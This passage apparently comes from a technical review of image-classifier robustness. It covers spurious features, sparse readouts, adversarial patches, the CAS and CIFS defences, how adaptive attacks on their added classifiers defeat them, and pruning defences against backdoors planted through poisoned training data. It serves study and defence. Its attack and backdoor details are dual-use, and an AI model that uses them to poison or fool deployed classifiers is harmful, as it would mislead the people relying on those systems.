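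The photographs are a deliberately hard test, because each had to be misclassified by at least two of four chosen classifiers and rank high on the component. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore also collected 30 photographs without this filtering, ten each of feeders, canal buildings and American flags. The adversarially trained network wrongly predicted "hummingbird", "gondola" or "flagpole" for 21 of them, and SpuFix reduced this to 7. The sample is small, but it is better evidence for the repair than the AUC. A network can also make many errors despite a high AUC. For example, a ConvNeXt-L with an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" predicted this class for over 70% of the photographs of handwriting.

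### Refitting the classifier to use few channels

A different approach is to change the classifier so that its features are no longer distributed at the readout. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, keep a trained network's channels and fit new readout weights $\beta$ with an added penalty, the elastic net:

$$\lambda\Big[(1-a)\,\tfrac12\|\beta\|_2^2 + a\,\|\beta\|_1\Big].$$

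The first term, the sum of the squared weights, tends to spread weight over similar channels, as the SVM penalty did in the AlexNet counts, so the elastic net gives two identical channels equal weights. The second term, the sum of the absolute weights, pushes many weights to exactly zero. Increasing $\lambda$ leaves fewer channels with nonzero weights.

After this refit, ImageNet classifiers need only 20 to 30 channels per class instead of 2,048. The table shows their accuracy with all the channels they use, with only the ten largest weights for each class, and with those ten weights removed.

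| Network | Readout | All | Top ten only | Without top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Original | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Sparse | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Original | 61.23% | 28.99% | 34.65% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Sparse | 59.99% | 45.82% | 19.83% |

The refit lowers accuracy by less than two points on ImageNet, though the ordinary network lost nearly six on a set of ten scene classes. The original readouts matter more for judging tools that inspect top channels. With only the ten largest weights per class, the adversarially trained network reaches less than half of its full accuracy, and it does better with only the channels outside the top ten. Singla and Feizi's ranking also uses the channels' average values, so its top channels may do somewhat better, but they inspect only five channels,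 in a network of the same kind.

Wong and colleagues tested whether people understand the sparse classifier better than the original. Workers saw pictures of five channels used for an unnamed class, with their weights, and chose which of three photographs the model would give the highest probability of belonging to that class. They were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse classifier and 35.6% for the original, where guessing gives 33.3%. Much of the improvement probably comes from the five channels making up a much larger share of the class score, which depends on 25 channels in the sparse classifier and 2,048 in the original.

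In another experiment, switching off one channel corrected over 30% of the sparse classifier's mistakes. For such mistakes, Wong and colleagues showed workers the misclassified photograph and a synthetic picture of the top channel for the wrong class. The workers agreed that the pattern in the synthetic picture was also in the photograph about 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen channel. People can therefore recognise the cause of many of these errors. But the 30% figure is for the sparse classifier, in which one channel is more likely to be decisive.

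If the sparse refitted model is deployed, the short list of channels describes its last step exactly. If the original model is deployed, the list is only a hypothesis about it, because the new readout may reach similar accuracy using different features. Similar accuracy is weak evidence that the models behave alike, since classifiers that are right on 74.03% and 72.24% of images could disagree on anything from about 2% to 54% of them.

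Some failures found in a sparse classifier also occur in the original model. Wong and colleagues edited photographs to add a chain-link fence, which their sparse classifier associated with baseball players, or water, which it associated with snorkels. This changed the sparse classifier's prediction and, in some cases, the original's. They have stronger quantitative evidence from a language model trained to detect toxic comments. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic sentences made the sparse version classify 74.4% of them as harmless, and the original 62.2%. The original therefore had nearly the same bias, although this had not been obvious from inspecting its readout.

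The opposite error is more worrying for distributed features. Suppose the original classifier relies on the 100 weak feeder channels and the refit can keep only 25 channels per class. If the channels for beaks and wings are individually more useful, the sparse classifier may drop the feeder channels altogether. An engineer who read its remaining channels would then wrongly conclude that the original doesn't use feeders. Testing the original classifier on a photograph of a feeder without a bird would reveal the mistake.

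### Searching for images instead of channels

One can also skip the channels and search directly for things that cause errors. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, do this with an image generator, a network that turns lists of numbers into realistic pictures. They change the generator's internal values by an amount $\delta$ so that it produces a small patch, paste the patch into photographs, and adjust $\delta$ to minimise

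$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y\big)\big] + R(\delta).$$

Here $A$ is the photograph $x$ with the patch placed at location $l$ after a random transformation $t$, such as a rotation. $C$ is the classifier, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the classifier gives the wrong target answer $y$. Since the average is over many photographs and locations, the patch can't depend on the details of one image. The penalty $R$ favours smooth, realistic patches that don't look like the target class. Otherwise the search could produce a picture of a fly to make the classifier answer "fly".

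In the main example, the search for patches that make a ResNet-50 mistake bees for flies produced coloured circles. This suggested that a real object with coloured circles might have the same effect. Pasting a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee changed the network's classification from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

This works even if no channel of the classifier has a meaning, because the search uses only the classifier's output and how that output changes with the patch. A feeder that raises the "hummingbird" score by 10 points counts the same in the search whether the increase comes through one channel or a hundred.

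Casper and colleagues compared several versions of the search, producing 250 disguised patches with each and testing every patch on 100 photographs. A patch counted as disguised if the classifier did not assign it to the target class when it appeared alone. Patches optimised pixel by pixel, without the generator, were the least effective at fooling the network. As a baseline, the researchers shrank photographs of the target class to the size of a patch. With these, the classifier's average confidence in the target class was only 0.0024, so a patch doesn't succeed merely by adding a small object to the picture. Some patches still worked after being printed and photographed, even though lighting and camera angle change the pixels.

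A person still has to interpret the patches. One person might decide that the circles matter, while another might notice their colours or the dark background. Pasting in a real object tests the interpretation, but a single traffic light can't separate these possibilities. Traffic lights without colour, or other colourful objects of the same size, would be useful controls. The search also finds whatever fools the network most strongly, which may be rare in practice, as traffic lights on flowers presumably are. Neuhaus and colleagues start from patterns in the training images, so their method is more likely to find errors that occur in ordinary use.

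### Sparsity as a warning sign

The tools so far try to name the feature behind a failure. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, instead ask whether the overall pattern of contributions shows that a model is in trouble. For each image and each fully connected layer, they compute $N_{ij} = w_{ij}a_j$, the contribution of input $j$ to output $i$. In a ResNet-50's last layer, these are the same products of channel value and readout weight that Singla and Feizi average. They call a contribution, or path, significant if

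$$|N_{ij}| > n \sum_k N_{ik},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs. They then record how often each path is significant for each class, and measure how far apart the classes are.

In InceptionV3, a convolutional classifier, training on ImageNet made significant paths rarer, while training on randomly shuffled labels made them more common. Running the normally trained network on ImageNet-R, a set of cartoons, toys and other stylised versions of ImageNet objects, also made them more common. The average distance between classes fell from 0.365 on ordinary images to 0.064 on ImageNet-R, and from 0.227 to 0.078 in ResNet-50. Khaitan and Banerjee conclude that sparser and better separated paths are associated with robustness.

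A small AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 doesn't fit this pattern. Its last layer became less sparse even with correct labels, and in the layer before, the network trained on random labels was the sparsest of all. The researchers suggest that a network may need an intermediate amount of sparsity. That is possible, but it makes the measure hard to use as a warning, because an engineer who sees sparsity change would not know whether the change is good or bad.

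The rule for significance may be part of the problem. In the four-channel example, the contributions to "car" are 6, −1, 0 and 1. Their sum is 6, so the threshold is 24 and none is significant. The contributions to "cat" are −3, 1, 0 and 1. Their sum is −1, so the threshold is −4 and all four are significant, including the channel that contributes nothing. Under the rule as printed, significance therefore depends mostly on whether the sum is negative. This would explain why exactly half of the paths were significant in an untrained transformer, where about half of the sums should be negative. If the threshold was meant to be the average contribution, not $n$ times the sum, only the 6 would be significant for "car", but all four would still be significant for "cat". Denser paths on stylised images might then be partly due to more negative class scores.

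Like activation sparsity, this kind of sparsity doesn't determine $k$. The framework could at most show that a model behaves differently on a new set of images. Finding the responsible feature would still require one of the other tools.

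## Defences that suppress or prune channels

Some robustness tools repair a network by suppressing or deleting the channels that seem to cause its mistakes, without anyone first identifying the feature responsible. This should work well if the mistakes depend on a few channels that the network doesn't need for anything else, because removing them would prevent most of the errors and barely reduce accuracy on normal images. If many channels contribute to the mistakes and also carry normal features, removing any one of them should help only a little and should also reduce accuracy on normal images. Researchers have tried such repairs against backdoors and against adversarial images, which are altered slightly to force an error.

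### Channels that adversarial images activate

Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial images, and success is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the network still classifies correctly. In the tests of the first two defences below, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. FGSM makes the change in one step, while PGD-20 and PGD-100 use 20 and 100 smaller steps. C&W is designed to raise the score of a wrong class above that of the right one. AutoAttack runs several attacks, and an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them.

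*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) compared how normal and adversarial images activate the 512 pooled channels before the classifier in a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. In normally trained networks, adversarial images produced larger values. In the ResNet-18, they also activated the channels more evenly. They often activated channels that normal images of the same class rarely activate, and they activated the usual channels less often. Adversarial training removed most of the difference in the size of the values, but adversarial images still activated many of the rarely used channels. A channel counted as active if it exceeded 1% of the largest value, so some of these channels may barely affect the prediction, although the pattern looked similar with a 5% threshold.

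Their defence, channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), adds a small linear classifier inside the network. Let $f_k$ be the map of channel $k$, $z_k$ its average and $M_{k,c}$ the added classifier's weight for that channel and class $c$. The classifier computes its own class scores, $\sum_k M_{k,c} z_k$, and the network then replaces each map with

$$\tilde f_k = M_{k,c^*}\, f_k.$$

During training, $c^*$ is the correct class. At test time nobody knows the correct class, so $c^*$ is the class to which the added classifier gives the highest score. The whole network trains on adversarial images $x'$ with the loss

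$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\hat p(x'), y\big),$$

where CE is cross-entropy, $p$ is the final prediction, $\hat p$ is the added classifier's prediction and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term.

The table gives the results, in percent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the end of training. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training.

| Training | Normal images | FGSM | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
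|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.27 | 60.46 | 46.50 | 48.97 | 41.90 |
| with CAS | 86.79 | 61.23 | 48.88 | 53.33 | 44.74 |
| TRADES | 83.50 | 63.68 | 52.80 | 50.90 | 47.46 |
| with CAS | 85.83 | 65.21 | 55.99 | 67.17 | 48.38 |
| MART | 82.16 | 63.91 | 52.67 | 49.44 | 45.45 |
| with CAS | 86.95 | 63.64 | 54.37 | 63.16 | 46.39 |

On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, adding CAS to plain adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 42.55% to 51.98%. The reweighting seems to matter, because when Bai and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-10 but kept the added classifier, robust accuracy fell slightly below that of plain adversarial training.

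The large gains under C&W are suspicious. With TRADES and CAS, the network is more accurate against C&W, which takes many steps, than against FGSM, which takes one. A longer search should normally find more errors, so the C&W search was probably poor. The same combination has an accuracy of 48.38% under AutoAttack, about 19 points lower than under C&W. CAS improves accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 to 2.8 points at the end of training and by 0.1 to 1.4 points at each network's best point during training.

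### Attacking the added classifier

The added classifier strongly influences the final answer. In the four-channel example, with pooled values (3, 1, 0, 2), suppose the added classifier has the same weights as the readout. If it predicts "car", the reweighted values are (6, −1, 0, 1), and the final scores are 13.5 for "car" and −6.5 for "cat". If it predicts "cat", the values become (−3, 1, 0, 1), and "cat" wins by 4.5 to −6.5, even though the original scores strongly favoured "car". With shared weights, the final score of the class predicted by the added classifier is always $\sum_k M_{k,c^*}^2 z_k$, which cannot be negative after a ReLU. An attacker who fools the added classifier can therefore make the defence amplify the evidence for the wrong class.

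Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, tested this by varying how much an attack concentrates on the added classifiers, of which their networks apparently had two. When PGD-20 considered only the final prediction, a CAS network scored 88.45%, more than the 86.73% it scored on normal images, so the attack was moving images in the wrong direction. This is probably because the choice of $c^*$ changes in a jump, and the gradient of the final output doesn't show how to trigger it. When the attack gave the added classifiers twice the weight of the final prediction, accuracy fell to 49.76%, still above the 46.62% of plain adversarial training. When it targeted one added classifier alone, accuracy fell to 45.29%.

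Under PGD-100, CAS was 1.5 points worse than plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 points worse on SVHN. Bai and colleagues had also attacked the added classifier by itself, and in their network it kept 47.99% accuracy under PGD-20. The results may disagree partly because each group built and trained its version differently. In either case, the double-digit gains under C&W disappear, and the remaining effect is a few points at most and possibly negative.

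### Selecting channels by their relevance

Yan and colleagues' own defence, channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS), also began with an observation about activations. They sorted channels by their readout weight for a class. In a normally trained network, normal images mainly activated channels with positive weights, while adversarial images amplified channels with negative weights, which count against the correct class. Adversarial training brought the two patterns closer together, but about 150 channels with negative weights stayed too active.

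Under the PGD-20 attack, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 recognised 69.0% of cars but only 16.7% of cats. The most active channels for cars were also those with the largest weights, while those for cats ranked roughly 26th to 125th by weight.

CIFS uses a probe, a small classifier $A$ inside the network, to estimate how relevant each channel is. It takes the two classes with the highest scores and measures how their combined score changes if channel $i$ rises everywhere by a small amount $\delta_i$:

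$$g_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial \delta_i} \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{top 2}} A_c(z + \delta)\Big|_{\delta = 0}, \qquad m_i = \frac{e^{g_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{g_j/T}}.$$

The network then multiplies channel $i$ by $m_i$, which is always positive. The constant $T$, here 1, controls how strongly the multipliers favour the most relevant channels.

With a linear probe on pooled values, $g_i$ is the sum of the channel's two class weights. If "car" and "cat" are the top two classes in the four-channel example, the relevances are (1, 0, 3, 1) and the multipliers are about (0.10, 0.04, 0.76, 0.10). Channel 3 gets most of the weight because it supports both classes, although channel 1 distinguishes them much better. CIFS therefore favours features that the top two classes share, and the later layers must distinguish between the classes. This makes CIFS less dependent on the probe's top prediction. Under PGD-20,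 the correct class had the highest score for 46.62% of images in a plain adversarially trained network but was among the top two for 71.71%. CIFS reached 47.24% robust accuracy when it used only the top class, 51.23% with two classes and 49.91% with three.

The table shows accuracy under PGD-100, in percent. The best epoch is the point in training at which the network was most robust.

| Network and dataset | Measured at | Adversarial training | With CIFS |
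|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Last epoch | 44.72 | 48.70 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Best epoch | 49.47 | 49.76 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Last epoch | 47.08 | 51.51 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Best epoch | 54.17 | 52.03 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | Last epoch | 45.81 | 47.49 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | Best epoch | 47.59 | 48.36 |

On CIFAR-10, CIFS raises robust accuracy by about four points at the last epoch, but at the best epoch it gains only 0.3 points on the smaller network and loses 2.1 on the larger one. Adversarially trained networks tend to become less robust late in training as they overfit to the attacks used in training, and CIFS mostly prevents this decline. Stopping training early would achieve about as much. Adding CIFS to TRADES lowered accuracy under PGD-100 from 48.83% to 43.65%.

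CIFS holds up much better than CAS against attacks on its added parts. Its accuracy under PGD-100 stayed between 48.70% and 52.82% for all nine ways of dividing the attack between the probes and the final prediction. The reported figure is the lowest of the nine averages, but an attacker could choose the most damaging setting for each image, so the true figure may be somewhat lower. Against AutoAttack, on 2,000 images, the ResNet-18 scored 46.20% with CIFS and 44.00% without it, again at the last epoch.

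### Making the class encoding sparse

A ResNet-18 trained with CIFS and the multipliers given above relied on a few channels for each class, while most of the others had readout weights near zero and rarely activated. Yan and colleagues also tried a gentler rule that reduces channels with negative relevance almost to zero and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. At the last epoch, the sparser encoding was more robust, with 51.23% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 49.87% for the gentler rule and 46.64% without CIFS.

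Accuracy on normal images fell by only 0.7 points. Nanda and colleagues found, using random subsets of channels, that a ResNet-18's last layer has far more channels than CIFAR-10 requires. A network can therefore probably learn to do without most of them whether or not they help an attacker, so the small drop does not show that the silenced channels were only harmful.

About half of the attacked images still fooled every version. If adversarial images worked only through irrelevant channels, suppressing those channels should have prevented most of the errors. The result fits a distributed account better, but it doesn't prove that the original attacks used many channels, because an attacker facing a new defence can redirect the attack through the channels that remain. Suppression also can't restore activity that an attack removes, and Bai and colleagues found that adversarial images weakened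 the usual channels as well as activating the unusual ones.

Later defences adjust features instead of switching them off. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the activations behind wrong predictions still contain clues to the right class, and propose recalibrating these activations rather than removing them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) rescales activations and reports better robustness than earlier add-on modules. The history of CAS is a reason to wait until other researchers have tested these methods with attacks designed against them before relying on such results. Still, the methods start from the premise that the same activations carry both harmful and useful information, which a defence that simply removes channels cannot separate.

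### Three channels in the first layer

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, tested more directly how many channels an attack needs. They ran a normal image and its adversarial copy through the first convolution, then replaced a few of the normal image's channels with those from the copy:

$$h^\Phi = h \cdot m^\Phi + h' \cdot (1 - m^\Phi).$$

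Here $h$ and $h'$ are the normal and adversarial activations, and the mask $m^\Phi$ is 0 for the replaced channels and 1 for the others. The rest of the network then classified the mixed activations. Unlike zeroing, this replacement gives a channel values that a real attack produces.

The first layer of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 has 16 channels, which form 560 possible sets of three. Coppola and Lee found that attacking the worst set lowered accuracy by 98 points on images the network normally classified correctly, while attacking most sets did little damage. Attacking the worst single channel lowered accuracy by 19 points. In an EfficientNetV2 trained on ten ImageNet classes, attacking some sets of four out of 32 channels lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. A small network that distinguishes the digits 3 and 7 suffered serious damage only when the attack reached nearly half of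 its 16 channels.

These results come from Auto-PGD, an attack that uses the full allowed change (again 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10). With C&W and another attack, HopSkipJump, similar damage in the ResNet-20 required replacing almost all the channels. This may be because these two attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error. Suppose the correct class leads by 5 points. A strong attack shifts the scores by 40 points, and three sensitive channels supply 24 of them, enough on their own to cause an error. A minimal attack shifts the scores by 5.1 points in the same proportions, so the three channels supply only about 3, and the correct class keeps its lead. The strong attack would then look sparse and the minimal one distributed, although each channel contributes the same share in both. In the actual tests, largely the same sets of channels changed the scores most across the attacks.

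Sensitive channels also tended to have filters with larger weights. Coppola and Lee suggest that large weights amplify the attacker's noise. This can't be the whole explanation for the ResNet-20 if it follows the standard design, in which batch normalisation follows the first convolution and cancels the effect of each filter's overall size.

The experiment used only normally trained networks, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training removes the sensitive channels. It also concerns the first layer, where each value in a channel depends on only a tiny patch of the image. CAS and CIFS work best near the end of the network, where the effects of many early changes have already combined.

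### Adversarial training makes channels denser

Adversarial training alters a network's channels without an added module. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, compared normally and adversarially trained ResNets and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They called a channel densely active for an image if its activations exceeded a threshold at 95% or more of its positions. Adversarially trained networks had more channels that were densely active for every image, and the number mostly rose with the strength of the attacks used in training.

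A ReLU has no effect on a channel that is always positive. The ReLU is the main reason to expect features to line up with single channels, so there is less reason to expect it for these channels. But dense activity, like activation sparsity, doesn't determine how many channels a feature needs.

Carletti and colleagues also found more redundancy. They compared the maps of each pair of active channels by cosine similarity and counted a channel as redundant if it belonged to a group with similarities above 0.95. The number of redundant channels rose with robustness. But this measure partly repeats the finding about density. If two maps have the same average $\mu$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ across positions, and their variations are unrelated, their cosine similarity is

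$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

With an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, this is 0.99, so two maps with entirely different patterns would count as near copies. Subtracting each map's average first would avoid the problem. Nanda and colleagues experimented with random subsets of channels instead and also found more redundancy after adversarial training, which supports the conclusion.

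Adversarial training alone produces dense and probably redundant channels, while adding CIFS concentrates each class in a few channels. The two ResNet-18s trained in these ways are almost equally robust at their best epochs, so robustness doesn't require one particular kind of encoding.

A network's robustness depends on its readout as well as its channels. Carletti and colleagues froze adversarially trained networks and trained a new linear readout on normal images. One network was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 against fairly strong attacks, which were limited in how much they could change the image overall rather than each pixel. With the new readout, its accuracy on normal images rose from 59.25% to 67.69%, but its robust accuracy fell from 22.85% to 8.71%. The channels were unchanged, so they must contain useful but fragile information that the original readout made little use of. The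 experiment doesn't show whether this information is in separate channels, which a tool could switch off, or in combinations of channels that the original readout also uses.

### Backdoors and the channels that stay silent

A backdoor's attack success rate is how often the network gives the attacker's chosen answer on images with the trigger. Many defences prune the network, and *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) states their common premise that particular subsets of convolutional components are responsible for the backdoor.

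The defender usually has a few clean images and no example of the trigger, so pruning methods rely on indirect signs of which channels respond to it. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) describes several such methods. Fine-Pruning (Liu and colleagues, 2018) removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, since these may activate only on the trigger, and then trains the network further on clean data. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (Wu and Wang, 2021) assumes that backdoor neurons are unusually sensitive to adversarial perturbations. It searches for damaging perturbations and learns a mask that removes the neurons most vulnerable to them. Entropy-based pruning looks for neurons whose inputs have an unusual distribution.

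All of these methods work only if the backdoor is separable from normal features and the sign each method uses identifies the right neurons. If the trigger works through one channel that is inactive on clean images, Fine-Pruning would remove this channel early, and the backdoor would disappear without reducing accuracy on clean images. Suppose instead that the trigger adds 10 points to the attacker's class through 100 channels, 0.1 points each, and that the class needs 4 points to win. Pruning would have to remove more than 60 of these channels. If they also respond to normal features, they will be active on clean images, and Fine-Pruning will remove them late.

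Even then, pruning might succeed if the normal features were redundant enough to survive the loss of 60 channels. As the defender removes channels, the trigger has to stop working before the network stops recognising the normal classes, which is more likely when the normal features are more redundant than the trigger.

Some evidence supports the premise behind pruning. According to *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer*, entropy-based pruning builds on the observation that inputs to backdoor neurons are distributed differently for clean and poisoned images, while inputs to clean neurons are not. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* reports preliminary results that pruning can also reduce backdoors in vision transformers.

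*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports that pruning failed against attacks on spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. In these attacks, the poisoned training examples keep their correct labels. The defence pruned the layer before the output, starting with the neurons least active on clean data, and stopped once accuracy on clean data had fallen by 4 points. For a convolutional network and a transformer trained on handwritten digits, the attack success rate didn't change. The two largest drops in success rate in any setting were 25 and 28 points, with standard errors of 14 and 27, so neither is clear evidence that pruning helped.

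The failure more likely occurs because the poisoned examples really do belong to the attacker's class. The network can then learn the trigger as one more sign of that class, much as a classifier learns bird feeders as a sign of hummingbirds, and may combine it with the class's normal features. The paper instead attributes the failure to the trigger sharing neurons with normal features because this kind of attack changes only the data, not the weights, but that is true of any attack through training data.

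The pruning result is consistent with shared neurons, but also with a separate group of trigger neurons that happen to be active on clean data. A researcher who knows the trigger could distinguish the two by removing the neurons that respond to it most strongly and measuring how much performance drops on clean images. A small drop would mean that the trigger was separable and that inactivity on clean data was the wrong criterion for finding its neurons, while a large drop would suggest sharing. In that case, splitting the shared channels, as Hesse and colleagues did with clocks and cauliflowers, might work better than deleting them, but their method requires images of both features, and a defender seldom has the trigger.

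*Temporal Poisoning* tested only the pruning step of Fine-Pruning. It expects the further training to restore clean accuracy without removing the backdoor, but did not test this. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* describes a defence, Feature Shift Tuning, that resets the final classifier and retrains the network without identifying any backdoor neurons. If further training can weaken a backdoor by itself, the success of the complete Fine-Pruning method doesn't show that the trigger occupied a few separate channels. Measuring the attack success rate after pruning and again after the further training would show which step weakened the backdoor.
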